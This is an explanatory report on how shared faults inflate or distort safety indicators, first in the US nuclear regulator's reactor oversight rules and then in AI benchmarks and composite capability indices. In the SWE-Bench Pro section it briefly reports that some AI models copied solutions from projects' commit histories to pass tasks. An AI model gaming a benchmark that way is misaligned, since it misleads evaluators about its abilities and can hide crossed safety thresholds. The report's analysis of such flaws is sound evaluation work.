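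If one protection is out of service, the chance of losing all four rises to 0.001, an increase of 0.0009. If a shared fault disables three, the chance rises to 0.1, an increase of 0.0999, which is 111 times as large. Three separate outages of the same length, one after another, would add only three times as much risk as one. The shared fault therefore adds 37 times as much risk as the three separate outages combined, and it deserves a stronger response even though it is a single fault.

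The table gives each single outage a severity weight of 1.

| What happened in the period | Records | Causes | Causes weighted by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated faults, each disabling one protection in turn | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One fault disabling one protection, entered three times | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One fault disabling three protections together | 3 | 1 | 111 |

Counting records is easy and requires no judgement about causes, but it produces the same total in all three cases. The count can still work as an early warning if the regulator sets the threshold using clustered data.

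Counting causes is better for judging how often people let something go wrong. It separates the first case from the others but counts the most dangerous fault the same as the clerical error. It also depends on investigators identifying causes correctly, and plants have an incentive to argue that separate faults were a single fault.

Severity weights distinguish all three cases only if they reflect how protections work together. A weight of one per lost protection would give the shared fault a score of three, the same as three separate outages. Good weights require a risk model, and a mistake in the model can hide a serious fault. One large score can also obscure a run of minor faults that points to poor maintenance. The NRC's frontstop and backstop limit both effects in its own index.

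Reporting both the number of records and the number of causes reveals clustering without a risk model. A reader who sees three records and one cause knows to ask why, but can't tell from the two numbers whether the fault disabled three protections or staff entered it three times. Pairing a count of causes with a count of serious events is more useful.

The NRC already has such a pair for scrams. One indicator counts all unplanned scrams, and the other counts those that required additional action from operators. In the archived NRC thresholds, the first turns White above 3.0 and the second above 1.0, so two complicated scrams in four quarters are enough to turn the second White. Having both indicators leads to more argument over how to classify scrams. In its 2026 paper on the NRC website, NEI writes that the second indicator has led to more formal questions than any other, without a matching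 safety benefit. NEI represents the plants that this indicator can count against, but the number of questions does burden both the plants and the NRC.

Adding a second threshold need not cause many extra alarms. In the example with an average of one sixth of a fault per period, suppose one fault in twenty disables several protections. If the regulator acts on either two faults of any kind or one fault that disables several protections, the chance of a response in a normal period rises from 1.2% to 1.9%. Nearly all the added responses would be to a single fault that disabled several protections.

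## How the US nuclear regulator treats two warnings with one cause

The NRC uses the Action Matrix to decide how closely to oversee a reactor. If one fault causes both a White indicator and a White finding, staff must not count both. That rule does not apply when one fault turns two indicators White, and until 2026 this exception could help put a plant under much closer oversight.

### The columns of the matrix

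The NRC issued the current matrix on 14 May 2026. It has five columns.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green inputs, or White findings that the plant identified itself | Carries out its ordinary inspections |
| 2 | One or more other White inputs | Inspects the plant's analysis of the causes and its repairs; a branch chief or division director meets the operator |
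| 3 | One Yellow input | Carries out a broader inspection and checks for itself how far the problem extends; the head of the regional office normally meets the operator in public |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow inputs, or one Red | Carries out its widest inspection, assesses the plant's safety culture and puts the operator's commitments in a formal letter; the operator meets the NRC's commissioners, normally within six months |
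| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Orders the plant to shut down |

The NRC places a plant in Column 5 by judgement, not by counting coloured inputs. It does so when it no longer has reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public.

Each input belongs to one of seven "cornerstones" of safety, such as mitigating systems (the equipment that responds to accidents) or occupational radiation safety. The cornerstones are grouped into three strategic performance areas. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) lists these as reactor safety, radiation safety and safeguards. This grouping mattered more in older versions of the matrix, when White inputs from the same group could add up.

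An input remains in the matrix until the plant passes the extra inspection for it. An indicator can return to Green before then, because old failures drop out of the period it covers. When that happens, the NRC opens a "parallel finding" of the same colour, which takes the indicator's place until the plant passes. Before the NRC adopted this approach in 2023, a significant finding counted for at least four quarters, even if the plant had already corrected the problem.

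### How staff avoid counting one fault twice

If poor maintenance disables a pump, inspectors may issue a finding about the maintenance, and the plant also has to enter the failure and the repair time in its risk-weighted index, the MSPI. Under the manual, NRC staff deal with the overlap as follows:

1. Each quarter, they check whether an indicator and a finding that are both White or worse have the same underlying cause.
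2. If so, they remove the failure behind the finding from the indicator and recalculate it. The indicator's official colour does not change.
3. If the recalculated indicator is Green, only the finding counts. If it is still White or worse, both count.
4. If they have a choice about which inputs to leave out, they choose the combination that leads to the more severe column.

In the earlier example of a system with two pumps, two failures to start gave an index of 2.56, which is White. Suppose the NRC also issues a White finding for one of those failures. Without that failure the index would be 0.72, which is Green, so only the finding counts. After three failures the index would be 3.74. Removing the failure behind the finding would leave 2.56, which is still White, so both the finding and the index would count.

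The manual does not define "underlying cause", and the result can depend on how broadly inspectors describe it. If the finding in the three-failure case concerns one bad repair, staff remove one failure and the plant has two White inputs. If the finding instead concerns a maintenance procedure that led to two of the failures, staff would presumably remove both, the index would fall to 0.72, and the plant would have only one White input. A broad description therefore helps the plant here, although in a risk assessment a broad description makes it harder to argue that a failure could not have spread.

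Under the current matrix, the plant is in Column 2 whether it has one White input or two. But an operator with several White inputs in one cornerstone has to analyse them together as well as separately. Under a 2021 procedure, the NRC already had its inspectors examine such common-cause analyses for wider weaknesses.

The rule can change the column when the inputs are Yellow. Suppose one failure adds 11 to an index otherwise near zero, turning it Yellow, and the NRC also issues a Yellow finding for that failure. Counting both would put the plant in Column 4. With the failure excluded, the index is Green, so only the finding counts and the plant is in Column 3.

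If the finding were only White, removing the failure from the index would leave the plant in Column 2. Staff could instead keep the Yellow index and leave out the White finding, which would put the plant in Column 3. The instruction to use the more severe column seems to require the second option. Using that column prevents a plant from getting a milder response to a Yellow indicator just because inspectors also wrote a White finding about the same fault.

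The manual is less clear about an indicator that improves by only one band. In the NRC's earlier example of three pump failures, each failure added 4 and the index was 12.4, which is Yellow. If one failure also led to a Yellow finding, removing that failure from the index would leave 8.4, which is White. Both inputs would count, but the manual does not specify whether the index counts as White, which would put the plant in Column 3, or stays Yellow, which would put it in Column 4. Counting it as White fits the purpose of the rule better, since the index is Yellow only because of the failure that the finding already covers.

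### The manual's radiation example

The NRC illustrates the rule with a plant that has lapses in protecting workers from radiation. Three lapses turn the indicator White, and the plant has three in the first quarter. Two of them drop out of the count in the third quarter, before the NRC has done its extra inspection, so the NRC opens a White parallel finding.

| Quarter | Occurrences in the indicator | Indicator | Parallel finding | What counts |
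|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 original | White | None | Indicator |
| Third | 1 original | Green | White | Parallel finding |
| Fourth | 1 original, 2 new | White | White | Parallel finding |
| First of next year | 3 new | White | White | Both |

In the fourth quarter, the NRC inspects the plant's response to the original three occurrences and keeps the parallel finding open. Two new occurrences have turned the indicator White again, but it would be Green without one of the original three, which the parallel finding already covers. Staff therefore leave the indicator out of the matrix.

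By the following quarter, the last original occurrence has dropped out and a third new one has taken its place. The plant has now had a second series of lapses before resolving the first. The indicator is White entirely because of new events, so it counts separately from the parallel finding.

The plant remains in Column 2 throughout. The April 2015 edition of the manual (NRC, 2015) used almost the same example, but there the plant moved to Column 3 in the last quarter because it had two White inputs in one cornerstone. Staff still have to work out which occurrences are new, but in the newer example their answer doesn't change the column.

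### The exception for two indicators

The rule applies when an indicator and a finding share a cause, but not when two indicators do. A single system failure can therefore turn two indicators White, and both count.

This could happen with the two scram indicators. Suppose a plant has had three scrams in 8,000 critical hours, one of them complicated, so both indicators are Green. A fourth scram, also complicated, would turn both White by raising the scram rate to 3.5 per 7,000 critical hours and the number of complicated scrams to two.

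The NRC does not explain the exception in its manual, but there are plausible reasons for it. The indicators measure different things, and a fault that makes a reactor scram and also complicates the shutdown is worse than one that only causes a scram. Counting the worse fault twice gives it some of the extra weight that a severity score would.

The exception is also easier to administer because a finding comes with the inspectors' account of what went wrong, while an indicator is only a number. To apply the rule to two indicators, staff would have to establish the cause of each failure in both, and plants would have a new reason to dispute those causes. The industry's guideline already removes some overlaps earlier, for example when a power reduction and the scram that follows have the same cause.

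The argument from severity is weak, however, because an indicator's colour depends on earlier events as well as the latest one. In the scram example, the plant was one event short of both thresholds. An equally serious scram at a plant with a clean record would have turned neither indicator White. A risk assessment of the event would measure the harm better.

The exception also makes the NRC's response depend on how a fault is detected. The NRC counts a fault once if an indicator and an inspector both record it, but twice if two indicators do. Under the April 2015 manual, one failure that turned two indicators White was enough to put a plant in Column 3, an example the NRC itself gave. Inspectors would then have had to look for wider problems, including in the plant's safety culture, even if the plant had only one fault to repair.

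### Why White inputs no longer add up

As of April 2015, a plant entered Column 3 if it had two White inputs in one cornerstone or three in one strategic performance area. The NRC changed the criteria that December. By 2025, a plant needed three White inputs in a performance area, so a single failure that turned two indicators White would move the plant into Column 3 only if the plant had a third White input.

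Gavrilas (2025) proposed in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (SECY-25-0045) that White inputs should no longer be added together. She was then the NRC's executive director for operations and was presenting the staff's case to the commissioners. A 2024 law and a 2025 executive order had directed the agency to make its oversight more efficient.

The staff argued that each White input represents limited risk and should lead to a proportionate response, without moving the plant into a higher column. The Column 2 inspection already expands when there are several White findings. Avoiding the larger Column 3 inspection would also free staff for other work. As evidence that the change was safe, Gavrilas noted that no plant had moved to Column 3 through accumulated White inputs since 2015.

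The staff did not cite double-counting among their arguments. If it had been the main concern, the NRC could have required the three White inputs to have different causes. That would have stopped one fault from counting two or three times while keeping the stronger response to three separate problems, but the NRC would again have had difficulty deciding which causes were the same.

The absence of cases since 2015 is weaker evidence that the change is safe than it looks. If one plant reached Column 3 through White inputs every five years on average, there would still be a 14% chance of seeing none in ten years. The staff's record also begins about when the NRC made the criteria more lenient. And if no plant was entering Column 3 through White inputs, the change would not have avoided any of the larger inspections, so its savings look small.

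Significant findings have also become rarer. King, who succeeded Gavrilas, reported that the NRC had made about 70% fewer findings above Green per year since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014. He attributed much of the decline to plant modifications that reduced the risk from a given equipment failure, and some of it to new thresholds for security findings. A threshold of three therefore became much harder to reach, which could equally be a reason to abandon it or to lower it.

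The staff acknowledged that a plant with persistent problems might stay in Column 2 for too long, but pointed out that the NRC can depart from the matrix if it needs to do more. It reserves such departures for rare cases, and the executive director has to approve each one. Under the old criteria, the third White input triggered the larger inspection automatically, whereas now a regional office has to notice the pattern and make a case for doing more.

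### The commissioners' votes

The commissioners approved the change in a memorandum of 26 January 2026 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Three of the five voted for it, one voted against it and one considered it premature.

Crowell dissented in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, arguing that three White findings in one performance area suggested a decline that needed more oversight. He also disagreed about the lack of cases since 2015, which he thought could mean that the programme was working as intended. Operators may have fixed problems sooner to avoid Column 3. The record isn't enough to tell whether this happened, because good performance for other reasons would look the same.

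In *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, Marzano supported matching the response more closely to the risk but wanted to consider the issue together with other planned changes, including the decision to stop counting White findings that a plant identifies itself. Marzano thought this might reduce the number of White findings enough to make the existing threshold a good indicator of degraded performance. The staff estimated that plants identified about 20% of White findings themselves. If each finding had an independent 20% chance of being excluded, three White findings would all remain in the matrix only about half the time.

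Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, supported the change, arguing that the NRC had not designed the oversight process to predict future performance. He trusted the inspectors stationed at each plant, backed by other routine inspections, to notice a decline. Wright (2025) also approved the change in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, a vote sheet with the same title as the staff's paper. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) lists the fifth commissioner, Weaver, as approving it.

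The voting record could be misread as showing a majority against the change, because it covers every proposal in the paper on one line for each commissioner. Wright, Crowell and Marzano each have a mark under both "approved" and "disapproved", but Wright's disapproval concerned a different proposal, about how the NRC tracks human performance and other "cross-cutting" causes.

NRC inspectors label findings by broad causes, such as human performance. The NRC counts the findings that share a cause because a weakness in how people work can affect many systems. Under the 2026 manual, 20 human performance findings within a year make a "theme". If the theme persists through three consecutive assessments, the NRC formally opens a cross-cutting issue, though this does not change the plant's column.

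According to Gavrilas, an NRC review found that plants with such themes were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within the next year. This is evidence that accumulated findings can be a warning of worse performance, even if each finding has little significance. The review examined themes, not White inputs, so it doesn't establish that three White inputs are a good warning.

Another 2026 change makes the themes less specific by replacing the 23 narrower labels inspectors used with three broad areas. This avoids arguments over labels, but 20 findings about human performance may have little in common except that people made mistakes.

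### What still leads to closer oversight

The change affects repeated records of one fault and separate faults alike. The table assumes that White inputs are in the same cornerstone and that the plant has no other significant inputs.

| Inputs | April 2015 | 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure turns two indicators White | Column 3 | Column 2 | Column 2 |
| The same failure, plus one unrelated White input | Column 3 | Column 3 | Column 2 |
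| Three unrelated White inputs | Column 3 | Column 3 | Column 2 |
| One failure turns two indicators Yellow | Column 4 | Column 4 | Column 4 |
| Two unrelated Yellow findings | Column 4 | Column 4 | Column 4 |

In the second row, the 2025 criteria treated a plant with two faults like a plant with three. The 2026 version corrects this, but it also puts the plant with three faults in Column 2, so a third separate cause no longer triggers a stronger response. For the column, this is an over-correction in the sense discussed earlier. The causes are still on record because the plant has to analyse its White inputs together.

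The exception for two indicators still matters when both are Yellow, because one failure could then put a plant in Column 4 without any other fault. The failure would have to be serious, but this is possible in principle where two systems share a component whose downtime counts in both indices, as it did in the 2002 draft of the MSPI.

Two Yellow findings can also count together even if they were never open at the same time. In one of the NRC's examples, a plant resolves a Yellow finding in the middle of the first quarter. In March, inspectors identify another problem, which the NRC later rates Yellow. A finding takes effect from the first day of the quarter in which inspectors identify the problem, so the new one counts from 1 January, when the old one was still open. The plant therefore goes into Column 4. This isn't double-counting, because the two findings are separate, but they would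 not have overlapped if the inspectors had identified the second problem in April.

The NRC can leave out a Yellow finding about an old design error if the error does not reflect current performance and the operator discovered it through a voluntary review and corrects it within a reasonable time. In the manual's example, a plant with one such finding and a separate Yellow indicator goes into Column 3 instead of Column 4, although the NRC still inspects the design error separately.

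All these examples involve unnamed plants, so they show how the rules should work but not how often double-counting has affected a real assessment.

The indicators may change. The NRC had planned to replace or expand the whole set, but King reported that its staff dropped the plan after concluding that it would bring less benefit than expected. They intended instead to review indicators case by case from January 2026. If the NRC accepts the industry's proposal to drop one of the two scram indicators, a complicated scram can no longer turn both White.

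In the same paper, King asked the commissioners to approve cuts to routine inspections. Together with changes they had already approved, the cuts would reduce direct inspection hours by 38%, although at least two inspectors would remain stationed at each site. The cuts make Marzano's concern about combined effects more pressing. Now that the NRC no longer adds White inputs together, it relies more on inspectors to recognise when several minor problems point to a larger one.

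## Shared faults inside AI benchmarks and composite scores

AI developers judge their models partly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers. OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on models that could do serious harm. A benchmark score can therefore be a safety indicator, and a chosen score can be an action threshold. The events it counts are right and wrong answers, and one fault can change many of them at once.

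Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item, and the simplest score is the percentage of items a model gets right. A composite index combines scores from several benchmarks, usually as a weighted average. The table gives invented examples in which each benchmark has 500 items and makes up 10% of an index.

| Fault | Change in benchmark score (points) | Change in index (points) |
|---|---|---|
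| The test script for one item rejects a correct answer | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| A garbled passage spoils ten questions | 2 | 0.2 |
| A short time limit fails slow but correct answers to 25 items | 5 | 0.5 |
| A grading program wrongly fails 25 items on each of three benchmarks | 5 on each | 1.5 |
| The model misunderstands one problem that appears in ten languages | 2 | 0.2 |

In the last case the marking is correct and the model really has the weakness. The score is misleading only because it counts one misunderstanding ten times.

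Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has dealt with several such faults in its Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, in September 2026 the company raised the time limit in SciCode, a coding benchmark, from 60 to 300 seconds because correct but slow code had failed under the old limit. SciCode then made up 10% of the index. In August the company had also replaced the separate grading models for three benchmarks with a single model. A mistake that this model makes repeatedly could now affect all three benchmarks, which together made up 30% of the index in September. The new grader may well be more accurate, though, since the company checked it against human judgement on two of the three.

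The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, reports that it found a few problems in a testing framework called Harbor during its first large runs. It contributed fixes, which matter because other evaluators also use Harbor.

An early mistake in a benchmark can also cascade, making later tasks fail. AA-Briefcase, one of the benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index, has 91 tasks in four simulated business projects that each last several weeks. A bad spreadsheet in the first week could ruin everything that follows, so Artificial Analysis can give every model the same standard version of the earlier work. This limits the cascade, but tasks in the same project still share source files, so a model that misreads one file may get several tasks wrong.

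### Flawed tests and leaked answers in coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before developers fixed it, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older version.

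By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

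In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used a different name failed. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for work that was not in the problem description. In one case, developers had fixed three bugs at once and the tests covered all three, but the model received a description of only one. The other seven had various faults.

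OpenAI selected problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that failed all 82 and solved the rest would score 83.6%, so models scoring around 80% may have been closer to the limit than they seemed.

These are 82 separate faults by the standard the NRC applied to scrams, where one cause means one repair. Rewriting the "get_annotation" test would not repair any other problem. But the faults have a common origin, because the benchmark reuses tests that developers wrote to check one particular change, not every valid solution. This way of building a benchmark would be the shared cause under the NRC's broader definition for risk assessments, and anyone who builds another one this way should expect more bad tests.

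The audit also found contamination, meaning that a model had seen the test material during training. This fault does recur across items. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. In one example, Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification number.

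Contamination matters more when the tests are bad, because a model that has memorized the original fix has also memorized the details the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score improved over six months. This doesn't prove that contamination caused the improvement, because earlier models may have solved some of these problems and some solutions may have been lucky guesses. The questioning showed that models had memorized some answers, but it didn't measure how much this raised each model's score.

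OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews then examined the flagged tasks:

- AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
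- Five engineers reviewed each task by hand. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete fixes, but this was the fault the engineers chose most often for only 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Models probably passed other broken tasks by guessing well or having seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions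 from the projects' commit histories (logs of past code changes). If models can read a history, that single fault can affect every task whose solution is in it.

Tests that are too strict make a model look less capable than it is, while leaked answers and tests that are too lenient make it look more capable. If a high score triggers extra safeguards, overly strict tests are the greater danger, because the developer may not notice that a model has become able to do something harmful.

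### Wrong answers in a mathematics benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Mathematicians reviewed each problem, and Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one problem in twenty had an error that needed correction. But a notice dated May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a second version the following month, and the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

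The changelog does not sort the errors by type, so the 42% is good evidence that many items were defective but no evidence that one defect recurred. Unrelated errors in an answer key still affect the score in the same way, because each one can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers of the new version. Epoch had corrected or removed 128 of the original 300 problems in those tiers. If the errors had made it impossible to get credit for any of those 128 problems, a model that solves 87% of sound problems would have scored about 50% on the old version and could not have reached an action threshold of 60%.

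Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the day of the release, reported that scores rose for all models but the rankings stayed similar. This is what one would expect if the errors affected most models about equally. A defective benchmark can therefore be useful for comparing models but poor for judging whether any of them has crossed a fixed threshold.

### Standard errors for questions in groups

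Items can also depend on each other even when none is faulty. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. The score is still a fair average, but it is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent questions.

The usual measure of precision is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a score and the average the model would get on endless similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought a correction for grouped questions from the social sciences to AI benchmarks. It starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for questions from the same group:

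clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group, so each pair counts twice.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 passages with five questions each. A model answers all five questions correctly for 100 passages, four of the five for 50 passages, and none for the other 50. It gets 700 of the 1,000 questions right, or 70%. The ordinary standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3/1,000, or 1.45 percentage points.

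For the extra term, two correct answers to questions on the same passage contribute 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Two wrong answers contribute 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and one of each contributes −0.21. Each passage has 20 ordered pairs. The sums are:

- 180 for the 100 passages with five correct answers (100 × 20 × 0.09)
- −30 for the 50 passages with four correct answers
- 490 for the 50 passages with none (50 × 20 × 0.49)

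Dividing the total of 640 by 1,000² gives 0.00064. Adding the squared ordinary standard error, 0.00021, gives 0.00085, and the square root of that is the clustered standard error, 2.9 points. The thousand questions are as informative as about 250 independent ones.

If an action threshold were 67%, the model's score would be about two ordinary standard errors above it, which looks like fairly strong evidence that the model has crossed the threshold. With the correct standard error, the score would be only about one standard error above it, which could easily happen by chance.

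Miller, who works at Anthropic, measured the difference with the company's models on two reading benchmarks, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column is calculated from the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
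|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 710 |

The correction for grouped questions is large for DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, and small for RACE-H, which has about three. An evaluator therefore can't apply the same correction to every benchmark with grouped questions.

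Repeated attempts at the same task raise a similar problem. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark three times, for a total of 198 attempts. Miller calculates the benefit of repetition for a benchmark where a model's chance of success ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. On that assumption, the 198 attempts are about as informative as single attempts at 119 different tasks. Further repeats help less and less, because they measure the model's consistency on those tasks and not its performance on others.

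Later work has mostly made these methods easier to use. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that calculates clustered standard errors from benchmark results, but it introduces no new statistical methods. It attributes Miller's threefold increase to repeated sampling of the same item, but his figure comes from DROP, where different questions share a passage. This difference affects the choice of remedy, because more attempts at the same questions would not fix a shortage of passages.

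When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing their scores question by question, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, his formula gives a variance for the difference in average scores that is half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated.

A clustered standard error can't reveal a fault that affects the whole benchmark. If a short time limit lowers the score on every group of tasks by five points, the differences between groups don't change. The standard error therefore stays the same, even though the overall score is five points too low.

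### How METR weights families of related tasks

METR, a US non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, adjusts the weights of related items as well as the standard error. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its suite contains families of similar tasks, and METR (2026) gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family.

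METR weights each task by the inverse square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16 tasks, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the family has a total weight of 4. The total would be 16 if METR gave every task a weight of 1, and 1 if it counted each family once. The square root is a compromise between treating the tasks as unrelated and treating them as copies.

The right weight depends on how strongly results within a family are correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, sixteen tasks provide as much information as four independent ones. The square-root rule is right for a family of four tasks if the correlation is 1/3, and for a family of 100 if it is 1/11. The rule therefore works for a suite in which larger families are more varied. Larger families may often be more varied, but the rule would still give too much weight to a large family of near-copies.

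METR calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing a new sample of task families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at each task. If a family is left out of a sample, so are all its tasks, and METR recalculates the weights each time. The intervals therefore reflect the risk that a few families happened to suit the model.

The weights seem to affect the results moderately. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared its usual method with a simpler one that used only overall success rates. The two estimates usually differed by less than 25% and always by less than a factor of two, and METR thought most of the difference probably came from the weights. METR (2026) has since enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, but new tasks add much less information if they resemble old ones.

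Task variety matters more when a benchmark tests whether a model almost never fails. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty for the measurement to work. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model might score only 98%, and its estimated time horizon at 99% reliability would be zero.

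### Composite scores that count one ability twice

Suppose an index is the average of three benchmarks, and two of them are nearly identical coding tests. The third tests science.

| | First coding test | Second coding test | Science test | Equal weight per benchmark | Equal weight per ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 80 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| Model Y | 60 | 60 | 80 | 66.7 | 70 |

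Model X leads if each benchmark has the same weight, because coding then makes up two thirds of the index, but Model Y leads if coding and science each make up half. Neither weighting is correct for every purpose, but an index should not give coding more weight merely because someone published another coding test.

The current Artificial Analysis index, version 5.0.1, limits double-counting by grouping nine benchmarks into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted 25%. If those weights stayed the same, a new coding benchmark would share the 25% for coding. The company also removed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, when it added a version of it called HLE-Diamond.

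Benchmarks in different categories can still overlap. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts as coding and makes up 10% of the index, while Terminal-Bench-Science counts as science and makes up 15%. Both require a model to use a computer's command line. A model that handles the command line badly would probably lose points in both categories, even if it understood the science.

The Epoch Capabilities Index works differently. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a method from educational testing that allows comparisons between students who took different exams. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

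1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near its level of difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates the capabilities, the difficulties and the slopes together, along with the amount of noise in each benchmark. Nobody has to choose weights by hand.

The published formula has no term for noise that related benchmarks share. If Epoch entered every benchmark twice, the method would treat the copies as new evidence, and the uncertainty ranges would shrink by almost 30%. Real benchmarks overlap much less, but the ranges are probably still somewhat too narrow. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, but four scores from similar coding tests would be weak evidence of general capability.

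*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the original version of this method and proposes using it to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. A shared fault could look like such an acceleration. If developers trained a new generation of models on data that contained answers to several benchmarks, all those scores would rise together and the index would jump as it would after a real advance. Anyone who sees an acceleration should therefore check whether it also appears on private benchmarks.

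### Looking for overlap in the scores

Analysts often use factor analysis or the related principal component analysis to find out how many separate abilities a set of benchmarks measures. The first principal component is the weighted combination of scores along which models differ most. If most scores rise and fall together, analysts may interpret this component as general capability.

But the method doesn't remove double-counting. In the example with three benchmarks, suppose the two coding tests have a correlation of 0.9 across models, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with the science test. The first component then gives coding 78% of the total weight, more than the 67% it gets in a simple average. The component reflects what the benchmarks have most in common, and that depends on which benchmarks people include.

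A single scale can also hide differences. Some benchmarks are easy for people but hard for AI models, so a single ranking by difficulty can't fit both. Adding more dimensions helps, and Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. It also added seven benchmarks to its main index in July 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Such additions broaden the index only to the extent that they differ from the benchmarks already in it.

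Safety benchmarks can overlap with capability benchmarks too. A model that knows more facts will usually do better on a test of truthfulness, even if it is no more willing to admit ignorance. If a safety benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with general capability across models, capability would account for 64% of their variance. An evaluator who treated high scores on both as independent would partly count the same improvement twice. Comparing models of similar capability would give a better idea of what the safety benchmark measures beyond capability.

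Two benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index handle this overlap differently. AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge, has separate components for accuracy and for avoiding hallucinations (false answers presented as fact). AutomationBench-AA, which tests office tasks, combines performance and safety in one score. A model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule, such as by changing records it should have left alone, no matter how much of the work it completed. This is a sensible way to discourage harmful shortcuts, but a score of zero could mean either that the model broke a rule or that it got nothing done.

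### When overlapping items help

One defense of overlapping benchmarks is that repetition makes tests more precise. An examiner testing whether a student understands fractions asks more than one question about them. Likewise, two coding benchmarks that rank models the same way may both be good measures of coding.

Averaging benchmarks makes a score more reliable if their errors are independent. Suppose two coding tests each have a standard error of three points. If their errors are unrelated, their average has a standard error of 2.1 points. If a shared grader or shared source code gives the errors a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the average is 2.8 points, so the second test adds very little.

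Two benchmarks' scores may agree across models because both tests measure coding well, or because both contain leaked answers from the same projects. Evaluators can't tell which from the correlation alone, but they can mark the answers again with a different grader or write new problems that were never public. If the scores still agree after such changes, the agreement is better evidence about the models.

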